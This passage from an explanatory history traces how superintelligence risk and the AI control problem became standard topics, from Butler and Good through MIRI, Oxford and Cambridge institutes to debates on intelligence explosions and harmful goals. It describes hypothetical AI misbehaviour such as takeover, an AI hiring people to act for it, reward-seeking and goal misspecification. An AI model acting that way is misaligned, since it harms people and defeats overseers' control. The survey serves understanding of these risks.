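# How superintelligence risk and the control problem became standard topics in the AI risk debate

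## The writers and organisations that raised the question before 2014

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the word usually refers to a machine, and the worry is that people might build such a machine and then fail to control it. In 2000 only a few futurists, programmers and philosophers worried about this, and several of them knew one another from internet mailing lists. By 2026 members of parliaments were debating the issue, and bills before the US Congress defined its terms.

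### AGI and existential risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A chess program that can beat every human player but do nothing else is not AGI. Superintelligence lies well above the human level, but writers on risk tend to treat it together with AGI because many of them expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, possibly quickly. The statistician I. J. Good named this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Real systems are hard to place on this scale because the same program can outdo specialists at some work and fail at things most people find easy. Informed people can therefore disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

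An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual definition, and Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that he was already working on it in 2001. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half the world's people might not count as existential if the survivors could rebuild, even though it would be the worst disaster in history. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if it killed no one.

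"Potential" is the part of the definition most open to dispute, because it requires a view of what the future should hold. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the first wave of research on existential risk to an openly transhumanist outlook, one that hopes to transform human bodies, minds and lifespans through technology. Bostrom's early concern was partly that machine intelligence might prevent a transhuman future. Someone who does not want that future can discount this part of the definition. The concern about extinction does not depend on wanting it, which may be why most of the public argument has been about extinction.

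The idea that humanity could die out from natural causes is fairly new, and Beard and Torres give four reasons for this. Naturalists mostly denied that any species could go extinct until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Before Darwin, most scholars set humans apart from the rest of nature. Religious accounts of the end of the world described humanity surviving in some form. And until the second half of the twentieth century, the heat death of the universe was the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone.

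### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Vinge

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a mock-solemn letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper. Butler proposed that people were breeding their own successors and would one day be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. People would lose control but survive, because the machines would still need human hands to feed and repair them and so would treat people kindly. Butler closed by urging readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they could not, they were already slaves.

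Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, took up Butler's idea in a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) that if thinking machines were possible, people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed to an existing checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He concluded that a machine may act faster than its operators can understand it, so that they realise too late that they should have switched it off. He argued that they therefore need to check, before they start the machine, that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire" and not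 just an imitation of it.

At a symposium sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which forecast the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which it drives progress and human forecasts stop working, and he named human extinction as one possible result. He doubted that laws could prevent any of this, because whoever went ahead would gain too great an advantage.

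Turing and Wiener both cite Butler, and Vinge quotes Good at length. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls most thinking on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative. That seems right about Butler, Turing and Vinge, who argued from analogy and trends, but a little hard on Wiener, who had a working program to draw on. None of the four left behind an organisation devoted to the danger.

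### How the subject looked around 2000

Outsiders who noticed the Singularity tended to treat it as part of a subculture. Red Herring (1999), a technology business magazine, profiled the Extropians, a transhumanist network whose members joked about a coming "technorapture", and compared their prospects in the wider culture with those of punk fashion. The article presented Vinge's Singularity as a still more radical idea. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, knew something about the field, but Joy (2000) recalled that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction until he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil and heard an argument that they were near. Kurzweil later predicted the Singularity for 2045 and expected it to go well. *The Next Big Thing?*, a Los Angeles Times review of Kurzweil's work, called such visions "as untested as they are seductive" and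 complained that he passed over the darker side of progress.

The best-known verdict came from Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, in *Our Final Century* (2003), a book about threats to civilisation. Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" (quoted in Burden et al.) and likened belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. Yet the same book lists superintelligent computers, along with runaway nanomachines, among the conjectural threats of the new century. Rees was looking for neglected dangers and still put the Singularity's main proponents at the fringe, so the subject presumably had even lower standing among scientists less interested in such dangers.

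### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000 and lists three founders: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer who had left high school to teach himself. From 2000 to 2006, the institute stated its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI with goals that are good for people. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term aim was to "directly implement" the Singularity.

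This was less reckless than it sounds, given what Yudkowsky believed. He expected the first AI that could rewrite itself to gain almost absolute physical power over the world. On that view, anyone who cared about the outcome had a reason to build that AI first and to design it well. Yudkowsky (2001) therefore set out, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. He also disagreed with optimists such as Kurzweil. According to the Canadian magazine *Maisonneuve* (2010), he politely heckled Kurzweil from the audience at futurist meetings. He asked whether the Singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer.

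It is hard to say when the institute gave up its plan to build advanced AI and turned to the dangers, and Burden et al. decline to date the change, but a few facts narrow it down. Yudkowsky has disowned most of his work from before 2002. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and concentrated there on finding and managing risks. Its tax forms kept the old statement of purpose until 2006 and gave a new one in 2007. The change probably took several years, and the forms were probably updated after the institute's thinking had shifted.

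From 2006 the Singularity Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a public conference. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute's leaders told supporters that the community had grown large enough for them to "Pivot to Research". MIRI later described this as a shift from "movement-building" to technical work.

Sources disagree on whether the institute changed its name in 2012 or 2013. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate body, took over the Summit, and as part of the deal the institute agreed to stop using a name that people might confuse with the university's. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013, so 2013 is the better date for the name itself. The announcement also provides a little evidence about the subject's standing. In the institute's market research on names, researchers had said they could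 feel awkward working for a body whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute's leaders chose a name that revealed little about its focus.

MIRI, which had set out to create a superintelligence, changed course again a decade later. In 2023 it shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, and began to argue for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people.

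### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Unlike the Singularity Institute, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had the backing of a university. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. Ough reports that a small part of this paid for Bostrom's institute, enough to fund a few researchers for three years. They were to study "big-picture questions" about humanity's future, including the worst dangers.

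According to Ough, the institute's early agenda was mainly the ethics of human enhancement. It included a European Union project on improving cognition and a workshop on whether engineers could one day copy a human brain into a computer. The institute worked on catastrophes at the same time, and in 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which ranged over asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology. Burden et al. describe the institute as focused on existential threats from advanced AI, among other large questions. That description fits its later years better than its first ones.

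AI became the main focus in the early 2010s, as machine learning began to advance quickly, and the staff largely wound down the enhancement work. Bostrom had begun a book on catastrophic risks in general, but its chapter on AI grew into the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). He also wrote with Yudkowsky, who had no academic post, and this helped bring some of Yudkowsky's ideas into academic publications.

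The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. Its closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy, which had housed it.

### The AAAI panel

Computer scientists mostly ignored the argument. One exception was Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society in the United States. In 2008 he convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

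The panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It did recommend more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and it suggested that the profession explain to the public why it felt comfortable about these risks. The panel came close to dismissing the idea, but leading researchers had still spent months on it and thought the public needed a reply.

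### Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute

Rees's career shows how the subject's standing changed. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype. The centre was set up to study and reduce several risks, including AI, that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. That broad scope suited Rees. In CSER's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, the interviewer says he fears human ingenuity far more than asteroids.

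Three years after the centre began, Rees (2015) wrote in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* that concerns about advanced AI were rising on the agenda, "and rightly". He acknowledged that some colleagues still found the scenarios too futuristic to worry about, but he thought people disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would advance, and that few disputed the direction.

Rees's view changed only partly. He had named superintelligent computers as a possible threat in 2003, and in *How soon will robots take over the world?* he still thought scientists "rotten forecasters". He had mocked the confident prophecy of an imminent Singularity. By 2015 he had come to think that the underlying concern deserved attention, and guidelines for researchers, even if one did not accept the prophecy.

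The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others in 2014, just outside the period covered here. Its aim was to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale harm. TimesLIVE's *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017) reports Tegmark's view that an intelligence explosion might not come soon, but that the questions it raised were urgent because they had to be settled before it came. In 2015 the institute asked for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and in 2025 it went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

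The people behind the four organisations belonged to one network and did not reach the same conclusion separately. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had corresponded as fellow Extropians, and Bostrom hired Anders Sandberg, one of his first researchers, from the same circle. Tallinn visited the Oxford institute and then helped to found the other two. The growth in the number of institutes up to 2014 therefore reflects the energy of this network, and its donors, more than how widely the idea had spread.

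### What makes a topic standard

Counting institutes is therefore a poor way to judge whether superintelligence and its control had become a standard topic in the AI risk debate. Three other tests are better because each depends on people outside the network.

- People who reject the idea still feel bound to answer it. Silence is the usual treatment for a fringe claim, so a reasoned rebuttal from specialists is a sign of standing. The AAAI panel is an early case.
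- Official bodies discuss it under its own name. This means governments, parliaments and international organisations, which rules out a scholarly society such as the AAAI. A debate on AI and employment does not count, and neither does a general reference to "AI risks". The speakers have to be talking about superintelligence or loss of control, and to say so.
- Legal texts define it. Whoever drafts a definition has to decide what falls under the term and what does not. A definition in a bill that never passes is weaker evidence than one in a law in force, though both show that legislators thought the term worth pinning down.

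All three measure a topic's standing, not whether the claims about it are true. For example, the US Congress has defined "unidentified anomalous phenomena", the official term that replaced "UFOs", in law without settling what any of them are.

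## Superintelligence and the argument for an intelligence explosion

Writers on the Singularity usually predict that machines will become far more capable than people and that this will happen suddenly, in an intelligence explosion. These predictions are separate, because a machine could become that capable gradually. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who expects superintelligence and agrees that change is accelerating, but sees no reason to think this step will matter more than earlier leaps in complexity. Much of the technical criticism has focused on the claim that the change will be sudden.

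### What counts as a superintelligence

The phrase "practically every field" in the usual definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on, so it could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

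Bostrom used the definition to rule out Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it could only play chess and was not vastly better than the best people even at that. Corporations and the scientific community are harder cases because they manage intellectual feats that no individual could. Bostrom excluded them partly because their members do not work together closely enough to form a single "intellect", and partly because they do much worse than one person at many things; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

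Bostrom's 2014 book kept almost the same definition, that a superintelligence far outdoes people in "virtually all domains of interest", but treated groups differently. It allows for a collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outstrip any existing cognitive system across many general domains. (The book's other two forms are a mind like a human one but much faster, and a mind of higher quality.) A corporation still doesn't qualify, but now because it is one of the existing systems that a superintelligence must outperform. The change matters for machines because, as Bostrom had noted in 2003, an artificial mind costs almost nothing to copy once the hardware is there. A very large team of copies, each no cleverer than a good engineer, might qualify under the 2014 definition but not the 2003 one.

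A system does not have to be superintelligent to start an intelligence explosion. Benthall (2017) observes in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that the argument needs only the "domains of interest" that bear on improving intelligence. A program that was brilliant at designing AI but very bad at unrelated tasks, such as running a meeting, would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, yet it could start an explosion.

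### Good's argument, step by step

The original argument takes up only a few sentences of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Burden et al. quote the passage in full, and it breaks down as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
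3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine, so it does not show that anyone will build one. I. J. Good thought that building one would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how the brain stores meaning.

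The third step is sound if "better" means better than people could design, but less secure if it means better than the machine itself, which an explosion requires. Good also compared the machine with "any man", but nobody designs a computer alone. A machine could be cleverer than every individual engineer and still make slower progress than all of them together. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a superintelligence would be better at research than any human, but only "possibly" better than all humans combined.

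The fourth step is the least supported. It assumes that each new machine can design a better one and that the gains do not shrink too quickly. Good gave no reason for either assumption and wrote only that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's proviso that the machine be docile limits only his conclusion that it would be the last invention people need to make. The intelligence explosion would happen whether or not the machine was docile. The proviso is also slightly circular, because people would depend on the machine's cooperation to learn how to secure its cooperation. Good wrote in the same paper that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he did not mean his argument as a warning.

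### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. In 2014 Bostrom offered a formula instead, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance (dI/dt = O/R). Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is. *Superintelligence 6*, a study guide for an online reading group on the book, describes the formula as true by definition. It proves nothing on its own, but it makes clear what someone has to believe to expect an explosion.

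At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom called the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement the "crossover". The guide uses Google as an example of a company far from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives almost no sooner. The feedback would be noticeable only if Google's products did most of its employees' work.

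A simple assumption is that, past the crossover, optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence, I. The pace of improvement then depends on how recalcitrance changes as I rises. In each case below, intelligence starts at I = 1 and at first rises at a rate of half a unit a year.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth | I after 1 year | I after 1.9 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
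| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = 0.5 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = 0.5 × I | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.6 | 148 |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = 0.5 × I² | Runaway, infinite at 2 years | 2 | 20 | No value |

In the last case, I equals 1/(1 − 0.5t) after t years, which grows without limit as t approaches two. Nobody expects a real system to become infinitely intelligent, so the model must break down before then, possibly after a very large rise in I.

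*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats these cases as points on a continuous range. Growth is proportional to I raised to some power r, and r is 0, 1 and 2 in the three rows. Constant recalcitrance, where r is 1, is the boundary between two kinds of growth. If recalcitrance falls by even a small power of I, r is above 1 and I becomes infinite in finite time. If it rises by a small power, growth is slower than exponential.

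The early figures in the table are close together, and measurements of AI progress are noisy. The Forethought paper goes further and argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the system behaves at levels it has not yet reached.

### Whether improvement gets harder

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low for a machine near the human level. One last insight might suddenly make everything else work, the machine's owners could buy far more hardware, and the machine could quickly read everything on the internet. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

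A comment under the study guide raises a good objection to this. If reading the internet is so useful, developers would presumably have their systems do it long before those systems reached the human level, and the same goes for buying hardware. That is roughly what happened. Developers trained language models on enormous amounts of text while the models were still poor at reasoning, so the easy gains from reading were largely used up early.

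Benthall argues that recalcitrance may well rise, because a system will make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. He also says, unfairly, that Bostrom never mentions this possibility. According to the guide, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from better diet, drugs, the internet and eventually computer copies of human brains. A narrower criticism is fair. A quick transition from crossover to superintelligence requires that recalcitrance not grow much in between, and Bostrom offers little support for that assumption.

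To find out which way recalcitrance runs, Benthall looked at one ability that any intelligent system needs, which is prediction. An ideal predictor starts with some expectations and updates them on data. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better expectations, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
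- It can get more informative data, but for that it has to deal with the outside world.

Benthall concluded that a machine could not get far just by rewriting its own code, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who holds data. His analysis shows that limits exist but not that they are near, and a system far below a limit can improve for a long time before the limit slows it down. The analysis also does not apply to a machine whose owners keep buying it hardware and data.

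An article on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, compares machine design with chess, where extra computing power brings less and less extra skill. If the rate of improvement grew only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after time T would grow like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The article's author finds this very plausible for machine design but admits that nobody knows. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of a philosophical paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites similar evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have led to only linear gains. The strength of that evidence depends on the scale used to measure the gains.

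### What the word "intelligence" measures

In a review of Bostrom's book in *machine learning futures 6*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) complained that it never defines intelligence, so he thought the argument went wrong before it reached any equation. He compared the intelligence explosion with the history of machining. Engineers long ago began using machine tools to make better machine tools, and the results became more precise than anything a human hand could produce, but this self-improvement ran up against physical limits. Engineers can discuss those limits clearly because they measure precision by tolerance, the error they allow in a part, whereas intelligence has no equivalent measure.

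Lawrence defined intelligence as using information to make decisions that "save energy" on a given task. This definition depends on the task, so it does not rank all minds on a single scale. He also doubted that one mind could beat people at everything. By his rough estimate, a human brain computes about ten trillion times faster than it can communicate, while for a computer the ratio is about ten. People therefore spend much of their thinking on guessing what others mean, and our emotional intelligence may come from this. A machine without this limit on communication might never develop emotional intelligence. If he is right, this is a problem for Bostrom's definition, which covers "practically every field", but less of one for the intelligence explosion, which needs only skill at designing AI.

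His other main argument was that errors accumulate as anyone predicts further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. He inferred that any explosion must level off. But he agreed with Bostrom that it would probably do so far above human intelligence, which concedes much of what Bostrom needed.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a similar complaint about definitions. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that the terms are vague, but denies that the argument uses them in shifting senses. It argues that some abilities must be fairly general, because people are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines but did not evolve a separate part of the brain for each. This is a fair defence of the claim that a machine could outclass people, but it does not support the claim about explosive growth, because a growth curve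 requires a numerical measure.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether recalcitrance is constant or rising can depend on the scale used to measure progress. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

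A runaway in finite time is more robust, because if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. One exception given in the paper is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This becomes infinite on the day the system stops making mistakes, but its reliability has only reached 100%. According to the paper, METR's widely used "time horizon", which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, is somewhat like this and could shoot upwards without the system becoming superintelligent.

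### Cegłowski's six premises

Cegłowski gave a talk against the idea and published it on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began by fairly setting out six premises he thought Bostrom's argument needed. First, thinking minds exist. Second, brains are ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what they do. Third, many other kinds of mind are possible, and intelligence isn't limited to the human level. Fourth, computers can still become much smaller and faster. Fifth, an electronic mind would work at electronic speeds and could move into a redesigned version of itself without relearning everything. Sixth, it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals.

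The premises about minds, matter and hardware establish only that superintelligence is possible. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the premises about speed and self-improvement. Cegłowski directs several of his objections at those premises, and MIRI restates and answers them one at a time in its response.

People cannot operate on their own brains to become better brain surgeons and then use the improved skill to operate again. MIRI replied that software differs from brains in this respect because a program can patch itself and restart, or copy its code to build a successor. That is true, but a program can be easy to edit even when it is hard to find an edit that would make it more intelligent. The ability to self-edit removes one obstacle to self-improvement but does not reduce recalcitrance.

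Cegłowski also pointed out that children need years among other people before they can think well, and that an AI might need something similar. MIRI's best reply compared one doctor's experience with a health system's records. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 250 days a year sees 100,000 in a 20-year career. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on a year of its records would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of practice. MIRI also suggested that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had probably played about as many training games as Lee had. This is hard to reconcile with Lawrence's observation that neural networks need far more data than people do for similar tasks. Machines seem to make up for slow learning with a larger volume of practice, which works only where records exist or where a computer can easily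 generate that practice.

Another objection was that a lone genius achieves little, because human power comes from many people pooling what they know. MIRI answered that a data centre could hold many AIs as capable as Einstein, each able to pass a new skill to the rest immediately. This partly closes the gap in Good's argument between outdoing any one person and outdoing everyone combined.

Cegłowski also doubted that intelligence brings control. He argued that Stephen Hawking, though much smarter than a cat, would have struggled to make one do anything. MIRI replied that a program with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in its carrier.

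### Chollet on bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for neural networks, accepted that systems can improve themselves but denied that this leads to an explosion. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that the world is already full of self-improving systems. Robots make better robots, wealth earns more wealth, and scientists use the results of science, yet none of these has led to an explosion. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he again explained that no system exists in isolation, so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. AI research depends on computers, mathematics, books and thousands of other people, and a better brain speeds up only one part of that. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises because each improvement leaves the harder parts to do.

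Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued more convincingly than Chollet about whether general intelligence exists. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that the real world does not present all possible problems equally often. It has stable patterns, and a mind that is good at finding patterns does well almost anywhere, just as human brains evolved on Earth but also worked on the Moon.

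He also answered Chollet's claim that a clever individual gains little power, which Chollet had supported by noting that people with very high IQs do not take over the world. All human brains are similar in design and size, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a different design could do. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed every human player.

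Yudkowsky and Chollet disagreed less about bottlenecks than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up the brains of AI researchers a thousandfold, while giving them computers but no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress would become perhaps 50 times faster, and that processors a thousand times as fast would speed up research at most fivefold. Both guesses allow for bottlenecks that remove most of the gain. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", which implies that speeding them up would gain almost nothing. They disagreed about how much bottlenecks would reduce the gain, and neither had data on it.

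Chollet had said that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has done so. This refutes Chollet's claim as stated and is some evidence that self-improving systems can grow exponentially, but it does not show that improvement stays equally hard. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, which the Forethought paper discusses, new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, but growth stays exponential because the number of people looking for them also grows exponentially.

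AI would change this, since machines could supply the extra researchers. The Forethought paper describes a model in which AI matches people at research and is used to make AI more efficient, while the amount of hardware stays fixed. As efficiency, A, rises, the same hardware runs more artificial researchers. The rate at which A increases is proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much output rises when more researchers work at the same time (it is 1 if doubling the team doubles the output, and lower if they duplicate work), and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Efficiency grows faster than exponentially if λ is larger than β, exponentially if they are equal, and more slowly otherwise. In this model, Chollet's view amounts to assuming that β is large.

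### The objections after AI joined AI research

Some objections from 2016 and 2017 were based on the limits of AI at the time. Cegłowski had argued, in MIRI's paraphrase, that existing systems were fairly simple mathematical objects trained on masses of data, and that adding data did not seem likely to produce self-improvement. Chollet called existing AI "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting pictures into categories. MIRI barely contested the point about existing systems and replied mainly that the problem was worth working on early, even if smarter-than-human machines were a long way off.

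By late 2026, AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several ways AI has contributed to AI development, including finding better algorithms for training neural networks and a faster way to multiply matrices, writing code for new systems and running experiments. Cegłowski was wrong to infer that systems that learn from huge quantities of data could not help to build their successors, though his description of the technology was reasonable, since today's systems also learn this way. Because AI now helps to build AI, the objection about brain surgery is also much weaker. Chollet's remark about narrow tasks no longer describes the leading systems.

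Lawrence's points about measurement and the limits of prediction still hold, because they never depended on AI being weak. Chollet's point about bottlenecks also holds, because AI can write most of a laboratory's code without doing most of its research. If programming took up half of a laboratory's research time and AI made it instantaneous, the research would go only twice as fast. The pace would then depend on whatever filled the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish or for new chips to arrive. The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence that the crossover is near.

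The Forethought paper gives the bottleneck argument a more exact form. Bostrom's formula treats improvement as continuous, but one AI system has to exist before it can help build the next. The paper calls the time this takes "generation time". If generation time never falls below some minimum, growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each generation. That would require generation time to keep shrinking, as it does in a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In his model, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, the faster AI doubles it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

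Real loops probably cannot shrink like that. According to the paper, AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but a better way of training the model takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and would probably stop producing gains soon if nothing else changed. In the paper's account, growth would plausibly speed up as AI replaced human researchers, settle into a much faster exponential when the loops could get no shorter, and finally level off.

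If so, Chollet was right that something else in the system would stop the acceleration, but progress could still be much faster than before. Even without an explosion, a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human rate into each year. People would then have a tenth of the time to notice that a system was going wrong and correct it.

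## Why a capable machine might have harmful goals

An intelligence explosion would hurt people only if the resulting machine did something harmful, and a machine that can do something may have no reason to do it. Yudkowsky (2006) called ignoring this the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". A superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect a future full of them. He accused both optimists and pessimists of the fallacy, because a machine that could cure diseases or wipe out humanity might do neither. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous therefore needs an argument about its goals.

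Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried that a machine with no feelings about people might harm them as a side effect of doing something else. They worried less about hatred or a wish for freedom, the usual motives of machines in films.

### Friendly AI

In 2001 Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one that is advanced enough to make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, whatever mechanism produces those actions. Much of *Creating Friendly AI* is about human traits that readers wrongly expect to find in machines. A man who is punched in the nose wants to punch back because evolution favoured ancestors who did. An inexperienced AI has no such instinct and might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To arrive at retaliation on its own, it would have to work out that the punch was deliberate and that people hesitate to hit someone who hits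 back.

On this view, a machine could be dangerous even though it would not rebel out of wounded pride. Yudkowsky gave the reason in a footnote about an AI that controls a city's traffic. If its only goals are to reduce congestion and get people places on time, it might start running over pedestrians to speed up the cars. It would bear them no ill will, but none of its goals would give it a reason to avoid killing them.

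He called this kind of gap extremely dangerous but was hopeful that designers could close it. In one scenario he discussed, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. He answered that everyone who hears this story immediately recognizes the outcome as unfriendly. People must therefore have some standard for judging such things, and an AI that fully understood the standard could apply it too.

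Three years later, Yudkowsky sounded less hopeful. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he distinguished choosing something nice for an AI to do from designing a goal framework that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species", and called the second "the hard part". He warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI that sought the reward users gave it for pleasing them might fill the same space with ever-larger records of its total reward.

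Coherent extrapolated volition was his proposal for what a Friendly AI should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. The AI should aim at what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where those wishes agree. Strong, settled preferences would count for more, so a clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a confused one held by 60%. Stopping something would require less agreement than making it happen. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

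Burden et al. point out that the proposal does not specify how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky himself thought that arguing about which goals an AI should have was a distraction for the time being, because nobody knew how to reliably give an AI any goal.

### Smiley faces and tanks

Yudkowsky developed the smiley-face example in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building what they learned into more capable machines as their basic values.

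He compared this with a well-known story about the US Army, though he admitted it might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 of forest without. It then sorted 100 new photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

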